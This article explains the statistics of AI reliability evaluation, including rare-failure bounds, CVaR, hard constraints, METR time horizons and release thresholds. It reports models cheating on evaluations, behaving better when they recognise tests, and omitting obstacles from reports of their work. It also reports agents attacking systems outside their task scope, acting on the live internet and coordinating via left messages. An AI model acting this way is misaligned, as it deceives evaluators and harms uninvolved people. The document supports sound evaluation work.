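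The theory comes from extreme-value statistics, which describes the largest values in big samples. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability P into a score, −ln(−ln P). For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases roughly linearly at high scores. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

The paper tested its forecasts on up to 100,000 generated prompts asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. It compared forecasts from small samples of these prompts with results from much larger samples. When the forecasts went from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes in that experiment, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so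 some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact harmful answer, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes other wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that marked useful instructions. Their predictions of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time. In another experiment, they gave a model varying instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions that included a power-seeking or otherwise misaligned option. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no instruction in the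 small sample had made the model choose the misaligned option.

An evaluator can combine the forecast probabilities into the chance of at least one failure in N uses:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}(1-P_i)$$

This is the exposure formula with a separate failure probability for each prompt. The result can be high even if no single prompt has a high failure probability.

The larger samples were at most about a thousand times the size of the small ones, and all the prompts in a comparison came from the same source. Forecasting for billions of uses requires extrapolating much further. It also assumes that the ten riskiest prompts in the small test show what to expect from even riskier ones. If a rare kind of prompt causes failures in an entirely different way, a small test may give no evidence of it.

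### Correlated trials, changed use and recognised tests

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but repeated trials on the same task share any feature of that task that causes failure. Suppose a model always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the others, and an evaluator runs 100 trials on each of 300 tasks. The chance that the 300 include no failing task is 74%, and in that case all 30,000 trials succeed. The rule of three then gives a bound of 1 in 10,000, although the true failure rate is ten times higher. Counting the 300 tasks instead of the trials gives a bound of 1%, which is the right bound if failures depend only on the task.

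Failures can also cluster in time, for example while an outside service is down. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model in which the probability of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. If a system fails in 1% of runs overall, but in 90% of runs that follow a failure, its failures come in groups of about ten. A test of 300 consecutive runs then has a 73% chance of seeing no failures, compared with 5% if runs were independent. In the paper's version of conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states how confident they are that such dependence exists.

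More trials can't correct for a test that differs from real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. If 1% of customers start using a model for something the test never covered, and it fails in 10% of those cases, the overall failure rate rises by 1 in 1,000, no matter how many clean trials came before. Testing on prompts from past use helps, but Jones and colleagues note that users find new applications as models improve and that attackers adapt. Changing the model causes a similar problem. If a developer finds a failure after 200,000 trials and retrains the model to remove it, the earlier clean trials were run on a different model, and the retraining may have introduced a new failure.

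A model might also behave more carefully when something in the prompt suggests a test. Suppose it recognises 90% of the trials and never fails in those. Then only 30,000 of an evaluator's 300,000 clean trials are informative about ordinary use, and the upper bound on its failure rate there rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the model recognises every trial, the test puts no limit on its failure rate in use. Importance sampling and extrapolation have the same weakness, because both start from the model's behaviour during the test. Realistic prompts reduce the problem, but to correct the bound, the evaluator would need to know what share of the trials the model recognised, which can't be inferred from a clean record.

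## Which rule to use when one failure outweighs many successes

Suppose an evaluator has run enough trials to know each model's true failure rate. Model A earns 10 in most trials but loses 2,000 in 1% of them, and Model B always earns 8. Counting wins favours Model A, while averaging the results favours Model B. The evaluator could also compare only each model's worst trials, or reject any model that fails too often and rank the rest.

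### Averaging only the worst trials

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the mean reward over the worst trials, up to a chosen fraction of all trials. Financial analysts use it for investment losses and also call it expected shortfall. To compute it, the evaluator sorts the outcomes from worst to best, takes them in order until their probabilities add up to the chosen fraction, and averages them.

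Model A's worst 1% of trials are all failures, so its CVaR at 1% is −2,000. Its worst 5% consists of those failures and another 4% of ordinary trials:

$$\text{CVaR}_{5\%} = \frac{0.01\times(-2000)+0.04\times 10}{0.05} = -392$$

Model B's CVaR is 8 at any fraction, so B ranks first.

The calculation uses only some of the ordinary trials, although they all earned the same reward. A common shortcut finds the cut-off reward and averages everything at or below it. Model A's 5% cut-off is 10, and every trial is at or below 10, so the shortcut returns the overall mean of −10.1. The definition in *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) avoids this problem and produces the −392 above. *SHARP* (2026), which compares language models mainly by the worst 5% of prompts in a test of social harms, gives its formula in the shortcut form, which makes little difference if few prompts tie at the cut-off.

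Acerbi and Tasche were arguing against value at risk, a measure widely used by banks that gives only the cut-off. By that measure, Model A beats Model B by 10 to 8, and would even if the loss were two million. Value at risk can also approve systems individually but reject them as a group. With ten independent copies of Model A, the chance that at least one fails is 9.6%, so the 5% cut-off for their total reward is −1,910, although the cut-off for each copy alone is 10. By contrast, the CVaR of a total is never worse than the sum of the separate CVaRs. For the ten copies, the sum is −3,920 and the CVaR of the total is about −2,090. The shortcut can lose this property when rewards take only a few values, as Acerbi and Tasche (2002) explain in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*.

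### How rare the failure has to be

Averaging and CVaR both reject Model A because it fails so often. They differ in how rare the failure would have to become before A ranked first. Let p be A's failure rate and L the size of the loss. A has the higher mean when

$$10(1-p) - pL > 8, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < \frac{2}{10+L}$$

The 2 is A's usual advantage over B, and 10 + L is the difference between a success and a failure. With a loss of 2,000, this break-even failure rate is the 1 in 1,005 found earlier, or about 0.1%. By the rule of three, the number of clean trials needed to show that A is below this rate is about

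$$n \approx \frac{3(10+L)}{2}$$

which is about 3,000 for a loss of 2,000, 30,000 for a loss of 20,000 and three million for a loss of two million. A smaller advantage also raises the number. If A usually earned 9 instead of 10, the evaluator would need about 6,000 clean trials at a loss of 2,000.

This requirement is stricter than maximizing expected reward demands. A's expected reward depends only on the average of the failure rates that the evaluator considers possible. If the evaluator knew nothing beforehand, the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development records puts the chance that the next trial fails at 1/(n + 2) after n clean trials. About 1,000 clean trials are then enough to give A the higher expected reward, and the other 2,000 raise the evaluator's confidence to 95%. But a model with half the break-even failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000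 trials without a failure, so an evaluator who insists on a clean record will often reject the better model.

CVaR requires a lower failure rate. When A fails less often than the chosen fraction α, its CVaR is

$$10 - \frac{p(10+L)}{\alpha}$$

so A ranks first only when p is below 2α/(10 + L). This is the averaging limit multiplied by α. The table assumes a loss of 2,000 and includes a hard constraint of one failure in 10,000 uses as an example.

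| Rule | A ranks first if it fails less than once in | Clean trials needed to show this |
|---|---|---|
| Win counting | 2 trials | 5 |
| Averaging | 1,005 | 3,000 |
| Hard constraint, then averaging | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| CVaR at 5% | 20,100 | 60,000 |
| CVaR at 1% | 100,500 | 300,000 |

Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this link between CVaR and the mean in *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation*. If failures are rarer than the chosen fraction and every other trial earns the maximum reward, CVaR is a rescaled mean. So evaluators who use CVaR still have to decide how large a loss to assign to a disaster. In this comparison, CVaR at 5% leads to the same conclusion as averaging with a loss of 40,190 instead of 2,000. Someone who chose 5% because it is customary has in effect raised the loss about twentyfold, perhaps without noticing.

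The choice of fraction can also reverse a ranking. Suppose Model C loses 100 in 4% of trials, Model D loses 2,000 in 0.1%, and both otherwise earn 10. At 5%, C's CVaR is −78 and D's is −30, so D looks safer. At 1%, C's is −100 and D's is −191, so C looks safer. If the fraction is smaller than the failure rate, CVaR no longer depends on how often the model fails. Model A's CVaR at 1% would be −2,000 even if it failed in half of its trials.

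### Estimating the worst cases from few trials

With 100 trials, the estimate of CVaR at 5% is the average of the five lowest rewards. For Model A, there is a 37% chance that the test contains no failures, which gives an estimate of 10, a 37% chance of exactly one failure, which gives −392, and an 18% chance of two, which gives −794. Repeating the test could easily produce a very different estimate. The estimated mean also depends on how many failures occur, but each failure lowers it by only 20 points instead of 402.

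Bourigault and colleagues reduce the error by restarting the agent from chosen situations, where the evaluation setup allows it, instead of running every trial from start to finish. The evaluator samples the next step from each situation many times and calculates how the results affect the worst outcomes of complete runs. The evaluator uses a small pilot test to find which situations contribute most to the uncertainty. In CliffWalking, a standard simulation in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, this method cut the mean squared error by 76% compared with complete runs of the same total length.

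The pilot can miss a rare outcome, and the method then takes too few samples from the situation that causes it. When six language models reviewed their own answers in six-call runs, the basic method did worse than sampling every situation equally for two of the models. A version that also accounted for how often each situation arises did much better. For questions about financial reports, where failures were rare, methods designed for the mean usually did at least as well as those designed for CVaR, as the rescaling result predicts.

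Other researchers estimate the probability of a severe failure directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, samples answers from it, and applies importance sampling to those answers instead of the test prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) raises the severity threshold in stages. If one response in ten passes the first threshold, one in ten of those passes the second, and one in ten of those passes the third, the most severe behaviour occurs in 1 in 1,000 responses. Each stage needs far fewer samples than a direct search would. Averaging, CVaR and hard constraints can all use these estimates because they all depend on the failure rate.

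### Keeping safety out of the overall score

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues recommend treating safety as a hard constraint, a limit that a model must meet before its other scores count. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, five times each. The original airline set had 50 tasks, but other researchers had found errors in 24 of them.

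The study used twelve measures. Four concern consistency between runs, three concern robustness to tool errors and changes in wording or data formats, three concern how well a model's stated confidence predicts its success, and two concern safety. The measure for consistent results takes the share p̂ of runs that pass a task and averages

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

over tasks. A task counts 1 if the model always passes or always fails it, 0.36 if the model passes four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it passes three.

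Consistency was low for all the models, including the newest. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily.

Safety improved more, with the newest leading models breaking far fewer rules on τ-bench. Severe violations were rare, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether rules were broken, and Rabanser and colleagues list this reliance as a limitation.

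They define risk as

$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{violation}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{violation}]$$

and the safety score as 1 minus the risk. They leave this score out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm 1% of the time. With the maximum severity of 1, its safety score is 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the overall score, the disasters would lower that score by only 0.0025.

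The same objection applies to the safety score. Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. An agent that destroys a customer's records in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a minor violation in 4%. Reporting the safety score separately makes it visible but doesn't distinguish these two agents.

Rabanser and colleagues credit the risk formula to Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). But Kaplan and Garrick call "probability times consequence" a misleading definition of risk, because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent minor loss. They prefer to list what can go wrong, with the probability and damage of each item, and to plot the probability of exceeding each level of damage. For an evaluator, this suggests a separate limit for each level of severity. Aviation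 regulators already do this, aiming for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and setting looser targets for lesser hazards.

Checking limits this strict requires far more data than a typical agent benchmark provides. The τ-bench part of the study had 130 ordinary trials per model. If a model committed no severe violations in those trials, the 95% upper bound on its severe-violation rate would be about 2.3%, or about 11% if repeated trials of the same task added no information.

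### Pricing a disaster or setting a limit

The main advantage of averaging is that it counts benefits and harms on the same scale. Kaplan and Garrick point out that people cannot avoid risk, only choose between risks, so they should weigh each one together with its costs and benefits. Rejecting a model is also a risk, because the process it would have replaced may fail more often.

A hard constraint does not allow this comparison. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000, and a third model earns 30 but loses 2,000 in 1.1 of every 10,000 trials. Its mean is 29.8, but it exceeds the limit, so the company is left with Model B, whose mean is 8. A similar model that failed in 0.9 of every 10,000 trials would be approved. Over a million uses, the rejected model would fail about 110 times and the approved one about 90 times. This difference hardly justifies opposite decisions, and no test of ordinary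 size could detect it.

The main objection to averaging is that someone has to say how bad a disaster is. People may reasonably disagree about the price of a leaked medical record, let alone a death. But they often don't need an exact figure. Solving the break-even condition for the loss gives

$$L = \frac{2}{p} - 10$$

At a failure rate of 1%, the break-even loss is 190, as before. Anyone who puts the loss from a failure above 190 should choose Model B, so people who put it at 2,000 and two million can agree on the model without agreeing on the loss. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the break-even loss is about 200,000. A manager who puts the loss at 50,000 and a regulator who puts it at a million will then reach opposite conclusions, so the decision depends on settling which estimate to use.

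Setting a limit on the failure rate also requires judging how large a loss to assign to a failure. If Model A's advantage is 2 points, a limit of one failure in 10,000 is the break-even rate for a loss of 19,990 points. If people argue for losses between 20,000 and 200,000 points, an evaluator could base the limit on the largest loss and allow one failure in about 100,000. Any version of Model A that met this limit would have a higher mean score than Model B for every loss in the range, but the limit would also reject some versions that have a higher mean than Model B for most of those losses.

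There are still good reasons to use a limit, one of which is that the benefits and harms often go to different people. If an agent saves thousands of customers a minute each and deletes one customer's records, averaging counts the saved minutes as compensation for the deletion, even though that customer receives almost none of them. A limit also stops a developer from making up for dangerous failures with small improvements elsewhere. And if the company sets the limit before testing, managers can't give a disaster less weight once they know which model that would favour.

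It is better for the company to require that the upper bound on the failure rate be below the limit than to reject the model if any trial fails seriously. Rejecting a model for any serious failure favors short tests, which are less likely to include one. Under the upper-bound requirement, a developer who tests too little fails automatically.

### When there is no later trial

Testers restore the database after every evaluation trial, but in deployment a failure may be permanent and prevent any later success. The mean reward per trial can then be misleading, even if the penalty for the failure itself is set correctly.

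Suppose a failure takes only 10 points off Model A's score, but the first one ends the service because the company loses its licence. At a failure rate of 1%, A's mean per trial is 9.8, which is higher than Model B's 8. But if the company plans to use the model 10,000 times, A will complete 99 tasks on average before it fails, for a total of about 980 points, while B will earn 80,000.

When failures end the service, the acceptable failure rate depends on how much the company plans to use the model. For N planned uses, A's expected number of successes is

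$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[1-(1-p)^N\right]$$

A's expected total is higher than B's only if p is below about 0.46/N, which is 1 in 21,500 for 10,000 planned uses and 1 in 2.2 million for a million. The ordinary break-even rate, 2/(10 + L), doesn't depend on the number of uses. Averaging still works if the evaluator compares whole deployments instead of single trials, or adds the lost future rewards to L.

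When losses multiply, the average can be high even though most outcomes are losses. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) repeats an example from the physicist Ole Peters in which each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average multiplier is 1.05, so the expected amount grows by 5% per round. But one gain and one loss leave the player with 90% of the starting amount. After 100 rounds, a player who began with $100 has an expected $13,150, but the median result is about 52 cents, and 86% of players have lost money. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts.

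*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) uses this kind of gamble to reject a textbook claim that it is wise to repeat any game with a favourable expected value. According to *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), the mathematician Gerolamo Cardano had already warned a gambler in the 16th century that after one unlucky throw "his loss may be greater than the net gain of many wins".

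Expected utility theory can also reject the gamble, because if utility is the logarithm of wealth, the average change in utility per round is negative. Traditional economists would describe this logarithmic utility as the player's attitude to risk, while *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* derives it from the way wealth grows over time. Both explanations lead to rejecting this gamble.

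An AI model's losses multiply in this way if it repeatedly invests the same fund, or if it keeps editing the same codebase, where later changes depend on earlier ones. They don't if a million customers each use it for a separate task, because one customer's loss doesn't affect the others. The average across customers then describes the total harm well, but it is a poor guide to what happens to a frequent user. If a model irreversibly destroys someone's files once in 10,000 uses, a person who uses it once a day for ten years has a 31% chance of losing them.

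### Where counting wins still makes sense

Win counting is defensible when no outcome is extreme. Suppose scores run from 0 to 10, Model A usually wins by 2 points, and its worst loss is by 10. Model B can have the higher mean only if A loses more than one round in six. If A lost that often, 30 independent rounds would include at least one loss more than 99% of the time. A writing assistant whose user reads every draft may be close to this case, because the worst result is usually a useless draft. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that moderate reliability may be enough when a person reviews an agent's work before it takes effect.

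An evaluator can also count wins among models that have met a hard constraint, provided the constraint is strict enough. If a failure subtracts 2,000 points and the limit is one failure in 10,000 trials, failures lower a model's mean by at most 0.2 points per trial. That can't cancel a usual margin of 2 points, but it could cancel one of 0.1. If a failure subtracts 200,000 points, failures within the same limit can lower the mean by up to 20. Model A could then meet the limit, win 99.99% of its rounds against Model B and still have a mean of about −10.

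## Practice: how evaluators and developers turn trials into decisions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for potentially dangerous abilities, published three estimates in June of how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handles software tasks (METR, 2026). The largest is more than twenty times the smallest, although all three come from the same evaluation and differ only in how METR counted the trials in which the model cheated.

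### Success rates expressed as a length of time

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half of the time. The test has more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. As Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explains, METR averages the model's success rate on each task and then fits a logistic curve, which falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer. If h is the 50% time horizon, the fitted probability of success on a task of length t is

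$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β controls how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

The horizon is much shorter at a higher success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. A logistic curve through these two points has a β of about 0.58. It would put the horizon at just under two minutes for 95% success and at about seven seconds for 99%. Those last two figures are not reliable, because they extend the curve far beyond the success rates that METR reports.

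In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph based on 50% success doesn't address reliability. That is a good objection if a company plans to leave an agent unattended. The 80% horizon doesn't settle the question either, because few of METR's tasks penalize mistakes, a difference from real work that METR itself lists and Witkin quotes.

The estimates also become less certain as models improve. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability.

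### Trials in which the model cheats

METR counts a trial as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The three ways of counting these trials gave the following results.

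| Treatment of cheating trials | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

How an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model attempts a long task five times, succeeding honestly once, failing honestly once and cheating three times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards those trials, and 80% if cheating counts as success. If the model cheats all five times, discarding those trials leaves no data, which happened to METR on several informative long tasks.

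Counting cheating as failure suits a buyer, who wants to know how often the model does the work within the rules. But it can understate ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have succeeded without one. Counting cheating as success overstates ability unless the shortcut would also work outside the test. Discarding the trials assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well in them as in its honest trials, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. METR's usual rule, counting cheating as failure, gives the lowest of the three estimates. A low estimate is cautious when someone is claiming progress, but not when the concern is that a model is more capable than it looks, so METR was right to publish all three.

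Each treatment also depends on detecting the cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an automated monitor to look for it in cyber tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes the rates as lower bounds, because the monitor misses some cases. Asking the models can't replace the monitor, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. For its published capability results, AISI also reviews transcripts by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate the scores.

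The monitor found cheating attempts by GPT-5.4 in 67 of 475 trials, or 14.1%. The Decoder gives rates of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4 is about 11% to 17%, so its place at the top of the list is uncertain.

METR considered none of its three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol a robust measurement, but it still assessed the model's risk. METR judged from the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared that the model was not far ahead of existing ones, and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

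METR's earlier verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max drew more directly on the trials. METR reported a horizon between 75 and 350 minutes and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. An interval that wide is good enough if both ends lead to the same decision. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice between 11 hours and 270 hours could have changed the decision, and more trials of the same kind wouldn't have removed the problem.

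### Dangerous abilities and the single success

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so evaluators often ask whether a model can complete a dangerous task at all. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

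Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 7% to 65%. But under the pass@k formula, even a model with a 7% rate would succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time, and a model with a 30% rate would do so 97% of the time. The uncertainty about the rate therefore barely affects the conclusion that the model has the ability. The average number of steps is more useful for tracking progress before any model has completed the attack.

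These calculations assume that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. In a real network, one clumsy attempt could alert a security team and end the attack. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Later results show that the counts are unsteady. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, while AISI later gave three of ten. This raised the success rate by half but didn't change the conclusion about whether GPT-5.5 can complete the attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would still occur in roughly 26% of such comparisons. The newer version also completed a second simulated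 attack, which no model had managed before, in three of ten attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement.

Failing every time is weaker evidence. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit. A report that a model "cannot" do something therefore needs to include the number of attempts and the token budget for each.

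OpenAI reports both single-attempt and four-attempt scores for a test of analysing compiled programs without their source code. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Astra leads by a little over 30 points on either measure. But the share of tasks left unsolved after four attempts fell from 31.3% to 0.8%, which matters more if the concern is a persistent attacker. If each of Sol's attempts at a task had independently had a 44.1% chance of failing, only about 4% of tasks would have remained unsolved after four attempts, so many of the tasks must have been nearly or entirely beyond its ability.

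By December 2026, success counts no longer separated the two best models on AISI's hardest simulated network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. AISI excluded GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run because an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra. Its median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

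Excluding a run because of an outside fault is reasonable, and one run makes little difference here. But a slow model is more exposed to such faults, so routinely excluding these runs could remove too many of its slow attempts. The configuration error is a more serious problem because it let the models start further inside the network than AISI had intended. The 23 successes show only what the models can do from that position, and more runs with the same error would not change that.

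### Harmful behaviour as a rate

Evaluators who study what a model does without instruction usually report rates, because one occurrence proves that the behaviour is possible but is little evidence of how risky it would be to release the model. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI gave models a security task in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked software outside the scope of the task. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

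How much these differences mean depends on the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, the rates would correspond to 14 runs for Astra, 3 for Sol and 0 for GPT-5.5. A gap as wide as the one between Astra and Sol would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 such comparisons, so Astra would clearly be worse than Sol. But GPT-5.5's 0 out of 48 would be compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, so it wouldn't show that GPT-5.5 was better than Sol.

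The 29.2% also doesn't predict how the model would behave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity, and the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The result also depended on the task's wording. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still carried out complete attacks, but only occasionally.

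OpenAI's own tests ranked the same two models in the opposite order. In a simulation of workplace tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra across 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. A serious flag marks behaviour that OpenAI rated at least three for severity, such as bypassing a safeguard on a live system.

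Both results can be right, because AISI's simulation concentrated on a situation in which earlier models had misbehaved, while OpenAI's covered a broad range of work. A model can improve across everyday tasks and get worse in one dangerous situation. Averaging the two tests would hide this, and the average would depend mostly on how many trials each test included. Even within OpenAI's simulation, Astra received fewer serious flags than Sol overall but more flags for searching for credentials.

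The workplace simulation is large enough to give a useful estimate of how often a rare event occurs. Astra had about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. If real use resembled the simulation, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags.

### Counting actions, runs or incidents

In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. The evaluation covered seven models, and AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

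| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Runs with an unsanctioned action | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of runs affected | 21% | 3% | 0% |

Ten of the 122 runs is 8%, but no single model had that rate. The overall rate depends on how many runs AISI gave each model. If Mythos 5 had received half as many, the overall rate would probably have been lower, even with every model behaving the same. The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each, so their clean records are weak evidence that their true rates are low.

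One persistent agent can take many actions in a single run, so 19 actions in 122 runs does not mean that 16% of runs included one. AISI warns that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most came from one sustained line of activity by a Mythos 5 agent.

The runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. If the nine affected Mythos 5 runs were independent, the 95% interval for the model's rate of affected runs would be about 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is greater because some of those runs might have gone normally without the first agent's messages.

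For a release decision, the run is usually the best unit to count because it is closest to one use of the model, so the company can multiply the rate per run by the expected number of uses. Separate actions are more useful for judging severity and designing safeguards. An evaluator who wants to measure a rate should also stop agents in one run from leaving anything behind for the next.

### From thresholds to release

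OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, including High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at higher levels. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI explains why it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The model had broken out of a web browser's protections and, in another test, gained full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI based its decision on such successes taken together. This applies the at-least-once rule to a few very difficult tasks, which makes sense for a threshold about what a model can do.

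Crossing the threshold meant that OpenAI needed safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorized actions by the model itself, but it didn't prevent release. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, its report on the models' tests, as placing both GPT-6.2 models at Critical for cybersecurity too. OpenAI released them with what it called its strongest safeguards yet.

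OpenAI often presents results on alignment (whether a model does what people intend and permit) as comparisons between models. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. A ranking like this supports replacing Sol with Astra, but it doesn't show that either model meets a fixed standard.

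In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra on alignment grounds after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was also less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

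The published accounts of the decision give no failure rate, number of trials or limit on failures. Jain's word "bar" suggests a fixed limit, but Jain also spoke of a trade-off, which suggests that managers weighed the failures against the improvements. Outsiders can't tell which happened, or whether OpenAI chose the standard before it saw the results. The difference matters for the next release, because a more useful model that fails just as often could pass under a trade-off but not under a fixed limit.

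OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced the next models in the series. The system card, as thezvi quotes it, reports that both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra fell short. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have been better at this than 6.1, but without a published limit, readers can't check how it passed. If the standard is similarity to the previous model, it can also loosen over time. If each release were allowed 10% more failures than the last, the failure rate would almost double after seven releases.

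Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR staff examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026 to estimate how much faster its models were improving. Using Anthropic's index of benchmark results, they estimated a speed-up of 1.9 times since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had reported 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed its threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

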